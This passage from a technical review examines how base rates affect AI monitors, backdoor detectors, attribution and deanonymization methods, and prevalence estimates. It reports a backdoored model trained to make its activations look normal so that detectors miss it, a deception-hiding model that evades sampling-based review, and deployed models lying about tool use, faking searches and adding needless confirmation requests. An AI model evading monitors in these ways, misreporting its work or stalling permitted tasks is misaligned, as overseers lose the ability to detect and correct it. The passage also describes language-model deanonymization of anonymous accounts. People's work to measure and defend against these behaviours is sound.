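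The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors often scored close to 1 on arithmetic, but on Llama they scored near chance on most other tasks. Other detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on mostly the same tasks, so running several together would add little. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only one name on each side, probably because the detectors could recognise the name.

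Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without comparing activations. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original output on the new case and the correct outputs on a set of trusted cases. If the same mechanism is at work in both, the two measurements should rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests that the model used an unusual mechanism on the new case.

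They tested it on models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger. The table gives AUROC at the end of training.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
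| Model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The last row shows how someone who controls a model's training can defeat a detector that relies on activations. The new method is slower because it runs the model many times and calculates gradients. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has flagged. The method also needs trusted cases in which both the model's answers and its reasons are known to be normal. Its performance fell only gradually as the share of trusted cases containing the trigger rose to 5%.

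These results are strong, but they come from planted flaws, which may be easier to separate from normal processing than deception that arises by itself. The false-positive rate on unfamiliar but harmless inputs is also uncertain. In an experiment with images, the method separated unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones. Keenan and colleagues count this as a sign of its generality, but it also suggests that the method could flag harmless inputs just because they are new.

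### When normal use changes

Even a complete and clean reference set goes out of date. Suppose benign anomaly scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. The same threshold flags 3.4% if the average benign score rises by half a standard deviation, and 9.2% if it rises by a full one.

The change can come from the model as well as its users. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked activations while models trained on new data. An alarm based only on how far the activations had moved flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless training. An alarm that also accounted for how long training had run flagged none on three of four models and 2.8% on the fourth. But this second alarm was built using examples of dangerous training, which an operator facing a new threat would not have.

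After a model update, an operator can run stored benign prompts through the new version and reset the threshold, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does for probes. This takes little labour, but strict thresholds need many prompts. With 10,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about ten scores determine the threshold, and the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%.

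The operator needs recent traffic to correct for changes in what users do, because stored prompts don't reflect those changes. If the operator treats that traffic as normal without checking it, a current attack may become part of the reference data. Checking 10,000 conversations at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, and the operator would have to repeat the work whenever use changed substantially.

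Waiting for evidence of a change saves labour but causes delays. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adds labels from a language model to a small number of human labels. In one simulation, the error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 using human labels alone.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) sets out how an operator should respond to an alarm. The operator records the new mix of traffic, collects labelled cases in the same proportions, and updates the detector's probes. The update goes live only if recall and the rate of wrongful blocking stay within fixed limits on held-out cases. If no update passes, the operator buys more labels up to a set budget, then retrains the classifier. In tests with simulated attack campaigns, the alarm typically went off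 when attacks had reached 11.5% of traffic. It would therefore detect a sudden surge of attacks but miss harmful sessions as rare as ten in a million.

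## Attribution when the true source may be missing

Attribution aims to name the source of a case, such as the author of a text, the model that generated an image, or the agent whose mistake made a team of agents fail. An anomaly detector can show that a case is unusual, but not where it came from.

The simplest methods choose the best match among *N* candidates. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026), a paper on tracing AI-generated images, calls attribution closed-set if it assumes every generator is known during training, and open-set if it must also handle new ones. An open-set method can reject all *N* candidates.

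### How a longer list produces more wrong names

Suppose a method compares a text with each candidate separately, and has a probability *m* of matching it to a candidate who didn't write it. If these errors are independent and the true author is absent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$a = 1 - (1-m)^N$$

With a false-match rate of 0.1% and 1,000 candidates, the chance of at least one false match, *a*, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A test on single pairs of texts and authors would show only the 0.1% rate, which looks excellent.

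How much this matters depends on how often the true source is in the pool. Call that share π, since it plays the part of prevalence. When the source is present, the method names it correctly in a share *c* of cases and names someone else in a share *w*. When the source is absent, the method names someone in a share *a*. The precision of the names is then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + \pi w + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

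If 100 of 1,000 texts were written by people in the candidate pool, and a method correctly identifies the author of 80% of those, it returns 80 right names. It also returns 569 wrong names for the other 900 texts, so only about 12% of the names are right. The share is still about 12% if the method also returns wrong names for the 20 texts whose authors it missed.

The table repeats the calculation for other pool sizes, ignoring cases where the true author is in the pool but someone else is named. The last column shows how low the false-match rate would have to be for half the names given to be right.

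| Candidates | Absent author still gets a name | Precision | False-match rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 0.93% |
| 100 | 10% | 48% | 0.093% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12% | 0.0093% |
| 10,000 | almost always | 8% | 0.00093% |

An investigator might expand a list from 100 suspects to 1,000 to make it more likely to include the culprit. Precision would stay at 48% only if the chance of including the culprit rose from 10% to about 42%.

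Real candidates resemble one another, so their false matches often occur on the same texts, which would make the 63% too high. Longer texts also reduce false matches. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) gives a statistical test of whether a text came from a known language model or an unknown source, and proves that both error rates fall exponentially with text length. If the false-match rate fell tenfold with every 200 extra words, a candidate list 1,000 times longer would need only 600 more words of text to keep the overall risk of a false match about the same. But the proof requires the unknown source to be distinguishable from the known ones, and a slightly retrained copy of a known model may be barely distinguishable from the original.

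### How a method can decline to name anyone

Most open-set methods add a rejection rule to an ordinary closed-set one:

1. Score every candidate and find the best.
2. Reject it if its score is below a threshold.
3. Reject it if its margin over the second-best candidate is too small.
4. Set these limits on cases whose true source is known to be absent.

Many methods set a threshold only on the score or only on the margin between the top two candidates, but the two thresholds catch different mistakes. Suppose a method scores a text by its probability under a model of each family's writing, as Ko and colleagues do, and gets 10⁻³⁰⁰ for GPT and 10⁻³¹⁰ for each of the other families (invented numbers). GPT's score is ten billion times higher than any other, so if the method rescales the scores to add up to 100%, GPT gets almost all of it. But if real GPT texts of that length usually score around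 10⁻²⁵⁰, GPT is also a very poor match, and only a threshold on the original score would reveal this. When two closely related models both score well, the small margin between them shows that the method can't tell them apart.

The calibration in step 4 needs a lot of data when the source is usually absent. If the source is in the pool in 1% of cases and the method identifies it in half of those, 90% precision requires *a* to be at most 0.056%. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 5,300 absent-source cases in which the method returns no name.

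The developers' choice of absent sources also matters, because calibrating on sources that look nothing like the known ones would make the limits too loose. *Progressive Open Space Expansion for Open-Set Model Attribution* (2023) counts a model as unknown even if it differs from a known one only in its random starting point or its training data, and simulates such similar models during training. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) uses unlabelled images from the wild instead.

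Closed-set accuracy can't measure any of this, because it leaves out cases whose source is absent. A common replacement is the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At each threshold, it plots the share of known-source cases that the method attributes correctly against the share of unknown-source cases that it attributes to any source. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) calls the second share, *a* in the formula above, the false-positive rate.

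The area under this curve has the same weaknesses as AUROC, so someone planning to use the method needs the values of *c*, *w* and *a* at a particular threshold.

### Website fingerprinting

Website fingerprinting attacks use encrypted traffic to guess which web pages people visit. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about cases where the true page is missing from the eavesdropper's list. In *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2020), Wang quotes critics from 2013, 2014 and 2016 who thought the attacks failed once people could visit pages outside that list.

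Wang collected 200 visits to each of 100 listed pages and one visit to each of 80,000 others, then calculated precision at stated ratios of unlisted to listed visits. The formula is the one above with *r* in place of (1 − π)/π:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{c + w + r\,a}$$

Some earlier studies counted *w* as part of the false-positive rate. That is a mistake because the ratio multiplies only *a*, so merging *w* and *a* understates precision when *r* is large.

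The Deep Fingerprinting attack correctly identified 94% of visits to listed sites and wrongly matched 0.5% of visits to unlisted sites to a listed one. Its precision was 99.5% when the two kinds of visit were equally common, but 14% when there were 1,000 visits to unlisted sites for every visit to a listed one. This was the highest precision at that ratio among the seven attacks Wang tested. The table shows four of them.

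| Attack | Precision at 20 to 1 | Precision at 1,000 to 1 | At 1,000 to 1, rejecting close calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fingerprinting | 86% | 14% | not tested |
| CUMUL | 70% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| k-NN | 62% | 3.2% | at least 40% |
| k-fingerprinting | 53% | 2.4% | at least 86% |

All of these attacks could already return "none of these", because Wang had trained them with an extra class of unlisted pages. The big improvement in the last column came from a version of the margin rule. Wang rescaled each visit's scores so that the best page got 1 and the worst got 0, and rejected the best page if the next few scored too high on average. For k-fingerprinting, the best limit was an average of 0.08 over the next three pages.

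With that limit, k-fingerprinting attributed none of the 80,000 unlisted visits to a listed page, and the 86% is a lower bound that allows for luck. Wang reports the best settings found, so the result may still be slightly optimistic. The rule helped CUMUL much less, perhaps because CUMUL's scores contain little information about confidence. Requiring four different attacks to agree on the page worked about as well as the best margin rule, with a precision of at least 84.5%.

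Rejection lowers recall, and Wang accepted any setting that kept recall above 20%. In an earlier version of the study, *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2018), k-fingerprinting with rejection found 32% of listed visits. Wang argues that an attack with recall this low is still a serious threat, since people return to the same pages and even a 10% chance of exposure is too risky for a whistleblower.

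The 2018 version also shows how much it helps to know that the true source is present. Wang gave the attack 100 visits, exactly one of which was to a sensitive page, as if an investigator knew that someone in a group had opened a leaking site. Even without the margin rule, k-fingerprinting picked the right visit 63% of the time, and ranking the visits by score raised this to 80%. If one visit in 100 were sensitive on average, but no particular group were guaranteed to contain one, the study's other figures imply that only about 12% of the unmodified attack's alerts would be right.

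Experiments on real traffic from Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, have led to opposite conclusions about website fingerprinting. In *Online Website Fingerprinting*, Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) reported accuracy above 95% when monitoring five popular sites but below 80% for 25, and concluded that attacks on more than a small set are probably infeasible. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* objects that Cherubin and colleagues trained their attack on traffic leaving Tor, where only a site's domain is visible, so different pages on one site got the same label. An attacker could instead visit the monitored pages and record the traffic. Trained this way, the Deep Fingerprinting attack detected 92% of visits to those pages with 96% precision.

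That precision assumes ten unlisted visits for every listed one. With a stricter threshold and plenty of unlisted traffic to train on, the same attack had a recall of 90% and a precision of about 80% at 100 unlisted visits per listed one. Its precision would fall to about 31% at 1,000 to 1 and about 4% at 10,000 to 1. The attack is therefore a real threat to someone who often visits a listed page, but much less useful for finding the few people who ever visit one. Privacy protections for users kept the researchers from labeling the real background traffic, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been visits to listed pages.

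A change of network affected some attacks far more than others. Robust Fingerprinting, which relies on timing, had a recall of 96% on a standard laboratory dataset. When the researchers trained it on visits from Australia and tested it on visits from Canada, its recall was 3%.

### Tracing text and images to a model

Ko and colleagues' method was nine percentage points more accurate than the next best on new subjects and model versions, but in their benchmark the true source is always one of the listed candidates.

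The same method can also test for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. It measures which source model the suspect most resembles. It identified the known teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tried. But even a model trained without a teacher resembles one source more than the others. Before accusing a rival on this evidence, a company would need to know how closely models trained without distillation usually resemble their nearest match.

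*MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark of book-length texts in several languages, includes test texts from language models that are missing from the training data. Each attribution method names a source only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which is chosen on a separate development set to balance naming known sources against rejecting texts from unknown ones. A rejection counts as a miss if the text's source was in the training data, and as correct if it wasn't. The final score gives equal weight to every model that generated texts. A threshold that balances the two well on this benchmark could be far too low for a school or a website where most texts come from people or from models missing from the training data.

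*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports closed-world and open-world results for the same classifier. The researchers randomly split 27 image generators into 17 known and 10 unseen ones, and repeated this five times. The classifier correctly attributed 95.8% of images from the known generators. When the researchers added images from the unseen generators and ranked images by the margin between the top two classes, the area under the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve was 0.875.

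The two numbers can be compared because the curve reaches the closed-set accuracy when the classifier rejects nothing. The highest possible area is therefore 0.958, and unseen generators lower it by about 0.08. An area of 0.875 is compatible with a classifier that attributes no images correctly until its threshold is loose enough that it also attributes almost 9% of images from unseen generators to known ones. The actual curve is probably much better than this worst case.

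The classifier had the most trouble rejecting fine-tuned models, which are existing generators with some extra training. They inherit the original's "fingerprint", and the classifier confidently assigned them to a known related model. That attribution is correct if the investigator wants to identify the model family, but it would be wrong to hold the original's developer responsible for an image that someone else's modified copy produced.

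### Identifying people with language models

A wrong attribution does more damage when it names a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) used language models to link anonymous accounts to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. The system summarises what each account reveals about a person, searches for the most similar candidates, has a language model choose among them, and gives the choice a confidence score. It abstains if the score is too low.

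In most of the tests, the candidate pool always included the right person. In one, the system searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 users of the forum Hacker News, after names and links were removed from the forum profiles. It found 45% of them at 99% precision, whereas an older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1%. Pool size mattered surprisingly little. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

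In a separate experiment, an agent with web access tried to identify 338 Hacker News users and named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly. These users too all had an identity to find, because the researchers had chosen people who once linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agent also proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. There was no answer key for the interviews, so the researchers checked the names against the transcripts and judged nine correct.

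Lermen and colleagues then removed the guarantee that the pool contains a match. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and had the system match earlier parts to a pool of 10,000 later ones. The pool contained a match for 5,000 queries and none for another 5,000. They measured *c*, *w* and *a* on these two groups and used the formula above to calculate precision for any share of queries with a match. They report recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one query in 10,000 has a match.

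The 5,000 unmatched queries are too few to support a claim about matches that rare. With a recall of 9% and a match for one query in 10,000, 90% precision requires *a* to be about one in a million. A single wrong name among the unmatched queries would put *a* 200 times too high, so the result must come from a threshold that produced no wrong names among them. If that threshold sat just above the highest-scoring unmatched query, the next unmatched query would have about a one in 5,000 chance of scoring above it. The table gives the precision at that error rate and at the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate when 5,000 queries produce no errors. Both figures assume no wrong names when a match exists.

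| Share of queries with a match | Precision if *a* is 1 in 5,000 | Precision if *a* is 0.06% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 82% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 31% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 1.5% |

The attack is still alarming in the upper rows, where most of the names would be right, but in the bottom row nearly all the names would be wrong. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare, but give this as a reason for not testing the strongest version of their attack there.

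They also varied the size of the pool and the rarity of matches separately. The right person was always in the pool when they enlarged it or extrapolated to a million candidates, and the pool stayed at 10,000 when they made matches rare. If each extra candidate added the same chance of a false match, a pool of a million would raise *a* from one in 5,000 to about 2%, and precision in the first row would fall from 98% to about a third.

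Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real use, because they see no reason for a well-calibrated attacker to guess wrong more often on an average profile. Real profiles may be vaguer, which should make the system abstain more. But a larger pool contains more people with the same job, city and hobbies, and the system may lack a reliable estimate of how common such a combination is.

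In a test on people who discuss films, thresholds on a language model's stated confidence gave much better results than the margin rule that worked so well for website fingerprinting, which uses the gap between the two most similar candidates. Ranking the proposed matches against each other in a tournament improved the results on the split Reddit histories, but in the film test it found only 0.7% of people at 99% precision, compared with 3.1% for stated confidence. The tournament used a weaker model, which may explain the difference. Developers probably have to compare rejection rules again for each task.

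### Blaming an agent for a failure

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, its developers want to know which agent to fix. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose with 184 logs of failed runs, each labelled with a single agent at fault. Finding the exact step at fault was much harder than identifying the agent, and the best method found the step only 14.2% of the time.

They tested three ways of using a language model to find the culprit:

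- *All-at-once* gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- *Binary search* repeatedly asks which half of the log contains the mistake, until one step is left.
- *Step-by-step* shows the model one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.

On a log without a failure, the first two methods would still name a culprit, because their questions are worded as if there were one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs contain a failure and all-at-once names the right agent in 53.5% of those, as it did in the test. It would then blame an agent correctly in about 27 logs and wrongly in about 973.

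The step-by-step method can reach the end of a log without blaming anyone, but, like a search through a long list of suspects, it has many chances to make a false accusation. If it wrongly flagged 2% of sound steps, and these errors were independent, it would blame someone in 18% of faultless ten-step logs and in 93% of faultless logs as long as the dataset's longest, which has 130 steps.

This may not matter during development, because developers usually run agents on tasks with known answers and can pick out the failures first. In live use, something else has to detect the failures. If a checker caught 90% of the failed runs in the example and wrongly flagged 5% of the successful ones, all-at-once would identify the responsible agent in about 26% of the logs it received. That is up from 2.7% without the checker, but about half the accuracy in the test.

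Failures with several causes are a different problem because they may have no single right attribution. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest. Suppose one agent looks up the wrong year at step 3 and another adds up the figures wrongly at step 8, and either mistake alone would spoil the answer. If "adjusting the later steps" includes repairing the sum, only the first agent's mistake is decisive. If the second agent would make the same mistake again, neither mistake is decisive, because the run still fails when only one is corrected.

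Zhang and colleagues report that several agents made mistakes in many of the logs, and that the annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. A method gets no credit for picking an agent that made a mistake but isn't the one in the label, so the 53.5% accuracy may understate how often its answer would help a developer.

Totals over many logs are more reliable than the result from any single log. In the logs from one hand-built system, all three methods attributed failures most often to the web-browsing agent, as did the human annotators. But this comparison also used only failed runs. On a mixture of successes and failures, the totals might mainly show which agent takes the most steps.

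The same question of which logs were used for testing applies to newer methods, such as the 2025 system RAFFLES, which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites. ProcessBench, a related benchmark for mathematics, already allows for solutions with no wrong step. Zhang and colleagues write that a model must either find the earliest wrong step in a solution or confirm that the whole solution is correct. An equivalent test for agents would include successful runs, failures caused by something outside the team, such as a website without the needed information, and failures with several acceptable culprits. It would report the rate of false blame separately for successful runs and outside failures, since developers will see them in very different proportions.

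## Estimating how common the target is in deployment

Calculating a detector's precision requires knowing the prevalence of its target, which few operators know. They can't measure prevalence just by running the detector on live traffic and counting the flags, because some flags are false alarms, and working out how many requires knowing the precision.

An operator can get out of this circle by measuring the detector's error rates on labelled cases. Rogan and Gladen gave the method for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Let *q* be the flag rate, π the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Flags come from targets and from benign cases, so

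$$q = \pi r + (1-\pi)f = f + \pi\,(r-f)$$

Subtracting *f* from both sides and dividing by *r* − *f* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

The true rate is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, all divided by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. If a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 5% of sessions, about 4.5% of sessions are targets.

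The uncorrected flag rate can be too high or too low. For this detector, misses and false alarms cancel out at a prevalence of 9.1%. If half of all cases are targets, as in many tests, the flag rate is 45.5%, which is slightly too low. If 0.1% are targets, the flag rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate.

AI researchers have begun to apply the correction when language models act as judges. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, reports corrected rates for its open-ended answers.

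### Why the correction fails for rare targets

The table shows the corrected prevalence for a monitor that flags 1.2% of sessions, at several false-positive rates and at recall of 90% and 45%.

| False-positive rate | Prevalence if recall is 90% | Prevalence if recall is 45% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.22% | 0.45% | 17% |
| 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.23% | 8% |
| 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3% | −0.11% | −0.23% | impossible |

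Halving the recall only doubles the estimated prevalence, but changing the false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points can reduce it to zero. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1.1% to within 0.1 points takes about 42,000 labelled benign cases, and the prevalence could then still be anywhere from zero to 0.22%. Scoring more live traffic doesn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is in the false-positive rate, not the flag rate.

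A negative estimate means that the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. This can happen by chance, or because the labelled cases differ from the live ones. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue fell below zero. The researchers estimated one of the judge's two error rates from only three labelled cases.

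Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through a medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had found 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected women. Corrected for these errors, the prevalence is 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from measuring the false-positive rate on only 32 women.

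Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the standard formula for this variance to decide which cases people should label. With *n* live cases, *m*₀ labelled benign cases and *m*₁ labelled targets, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(r-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{\pi^2\, r(1-r)}{m_1}\right]$$

When targets are rare, π² is tiny and the last term hardly matters. If a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and prevalence is 0.1%, the best split of a labelling budget is more than 300 benign cases for each target. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten of each to get rough error rates, then using those rates to divide the rest of the budget. The factor in front of the brackets is large when a detector flags targets only slightly more often than benign cases, and *Bias and Uncertainty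 in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for such detectors.

A split that favours benign cases so heavily measures recall poorly, and a large error in recall still matters. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge for customer-service-style transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known error patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false-positive rate. If it flags nothing and its recall hasn't been measured, the true rate could be anything. The same is true of the absence of top-severity alerts from OpenAI's monitor for coding agents. If recall is known to be 20%, no flags in 10,000 cases would put the true rate below about 0.15%.

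The correction also requires both error rates to stay the same on live traffic. The false-positive rate often changes. For example, the same monitor for hijacked agents flagged 2.5% of benign sessions in one setting and 31.3% in another. An operator therefore needs labels from the live traffic.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged cases

With live labels, an operator can estimate prevalence without using any test results. Reviewers read a random sample of flagged cases to find the precision, *p*, and a random sample of unflagged cases to find the share that are missed targets, *m*. Then

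$$\pi = q\,p + (1-q)\,m, \qquad r = \frac{q\,p}{q\,p+(1-q)\,m}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 12,000 of a million sessions, and reviewers sample 500 of the flagged sessions and find that 50 are harmful. About 1,200 of the flagged sessions are then harmful, so prevalence is at least about 0.12%. It could be higher, depending on how many of the 988,000 unflagged sessions are harmful. The table applies the rule of three to samples in which reviewers find nothing harmful.

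| Unflagged sessions read | Harmful sessions that could have been missed | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,900 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 80% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 98% |

Estimating recall takes far more reviewing than estimating precision. If the true recall is 90%, the monitor missed about 133 harmful sessions, and reviewers would have to read an average of 7,400 unflagged sessions to find one of them. Finding 30, enough for a rough estimate of recall, would take about 7,400 hours at two minutes per session. If only ten sessions in the million were harmful and the monitor caught nine, reviewers would have to find the one it missed among nearly a million unflagged sessions.

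Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly judge 0.1% of benign sessions harmful, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions will yield about ten false discoveries and one or two real ones. A second reviewer can check the few sessions that the first marks as harmful, but nobody rechecks the thousands marked as benign. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that the rarity of targets itself distorts reviewers' judgement, which is known as the prevalence effect.

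Sampling can be more efficient if it favours suspicious cases and the estimate then corrects for this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of entering the sample rises with its number of views and with a classifier's risk score. Each sampled item is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. The classifier's mistakes make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, as long as every item has some chance of selection.

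Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Before launching a new measurement, it compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people. Dobi and colleagues pay most attention to the model's false positives, because these distort the estimate far more than misses do when prevalence is low. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected estimate, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It also distrusts any sudden rise until staff have rechecked the labels.

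Weighted sampling would help an AI company find missed targets only if those targets still score higher than most benign cases. A model that hides its deception well may produce transcripts with very low scores. The sample would then contain few of these transcripts, and each one found would be weighted so heavily that it could change the estimate substantially.

### Datasets collected by a detector

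Researchers sometimes skip labelling and treat whatever a detector flags as a dataset of real cases. *Prevalence Determines Precision*, a September 2026 study, shows how this affects later research. Its detector scanned share-index futures for price jumps caused by US economic announcements, and the researchers could check every detection against the official calendar.

Of the 844 "announcements" the detector reported, 498 (59%) had never happened. Precision ranged from 18.3% to 100% across the three pools of dates it searched, and the overall figure does not represent any of them. Nobody could calculate these figures from the detector's list alone, because nothing in it distinguishes the false events from the real ones.

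The false events were times when prices happened to move, so they looked somewhat like real announcements rather than random noise. Five seconds after a real announcement, prices had moved by an average of 0.79 hundredths of a percent in the direction they would later take, compared with 0.48 in the detector's list. The false events therefore made the effect look weaker. But as a share of the final movement, the early movement was 8.2% in the detector's list and 6.8% in the official list, which made the effect look stronger, so a researcher can't assume that contamination makes a result conservative.

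The study recommends reporting five numbers with any such dataset: the prevalence in the pool that was searched, the detector's recall and false-positive rate, the share of false cases, and how large the false cases are relative to the true ones. The data are financial and come from one faulty detector, so the percentages won't carry over to AI safety, but the mechanism will. If a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate collected "deceptive" transcripts from traffic in which 0.1% were deceptive, about 92% of the collection would be honest. A new monitor tested on that collection would be marked correct when it repeated the old one's false alarms, and the test would contain none of the deception that the old monitor missed.

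### Forecasting from past conversations

A developer also wants to know how often a model will misbehave before releasing it, when there is no live traffic to sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI introduced in June 2026:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
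2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind, and use a language model to measure how often it occurs.
5. After release, grade real responses in the same way and compare the rates.

Because the conversations are real, they contain few signs to the new model that it is being tested. A detector that looked for such signs classified at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

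Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 categories after the model's release but before looking at the results. The table gives rates for six of these categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
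| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2's would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

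Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat that simple assumption. It was closer in 11 of them, but slightly worse on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell before release which ones they will be. Across three releases, the simulation also correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts.

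To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again. Any difference from its actual rates must then come from the simulation, not from a change in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, and without them the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers suspect was the main cause, a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that serves users.

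These are forecasts of how often a grader flags misbehaviour, which is not the same as how often misbehaviour occurs. The predicted and actual rates both come from the same grader, so its false positives are counted in both and don't show up as forecasting errors. A false-positive rate of 0.005% could account for every case of extremism in the table. The forecasts can therefore match the measured rates even if some of those rates are far too high.

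### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, graded the responses in 19 categories, and compared the rates with those in real traffic.

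For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all the models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The actual rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so even predictions this loose could separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the real rate, although those conversations were recorded long before the model existed.

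The predictions were worst for six categories connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few very large errors must account for much of that figure, since the six categories make up almost a third of the predictions and only 5% of all predictions were wrong by more than a factor of 11. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, so they contain little that resembles agentic work. The study compared its predictions with ChatGPT traffic, which includes far less agentic work than OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so the errors for coding agents could be larger still.

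Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on model misbehaviour from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

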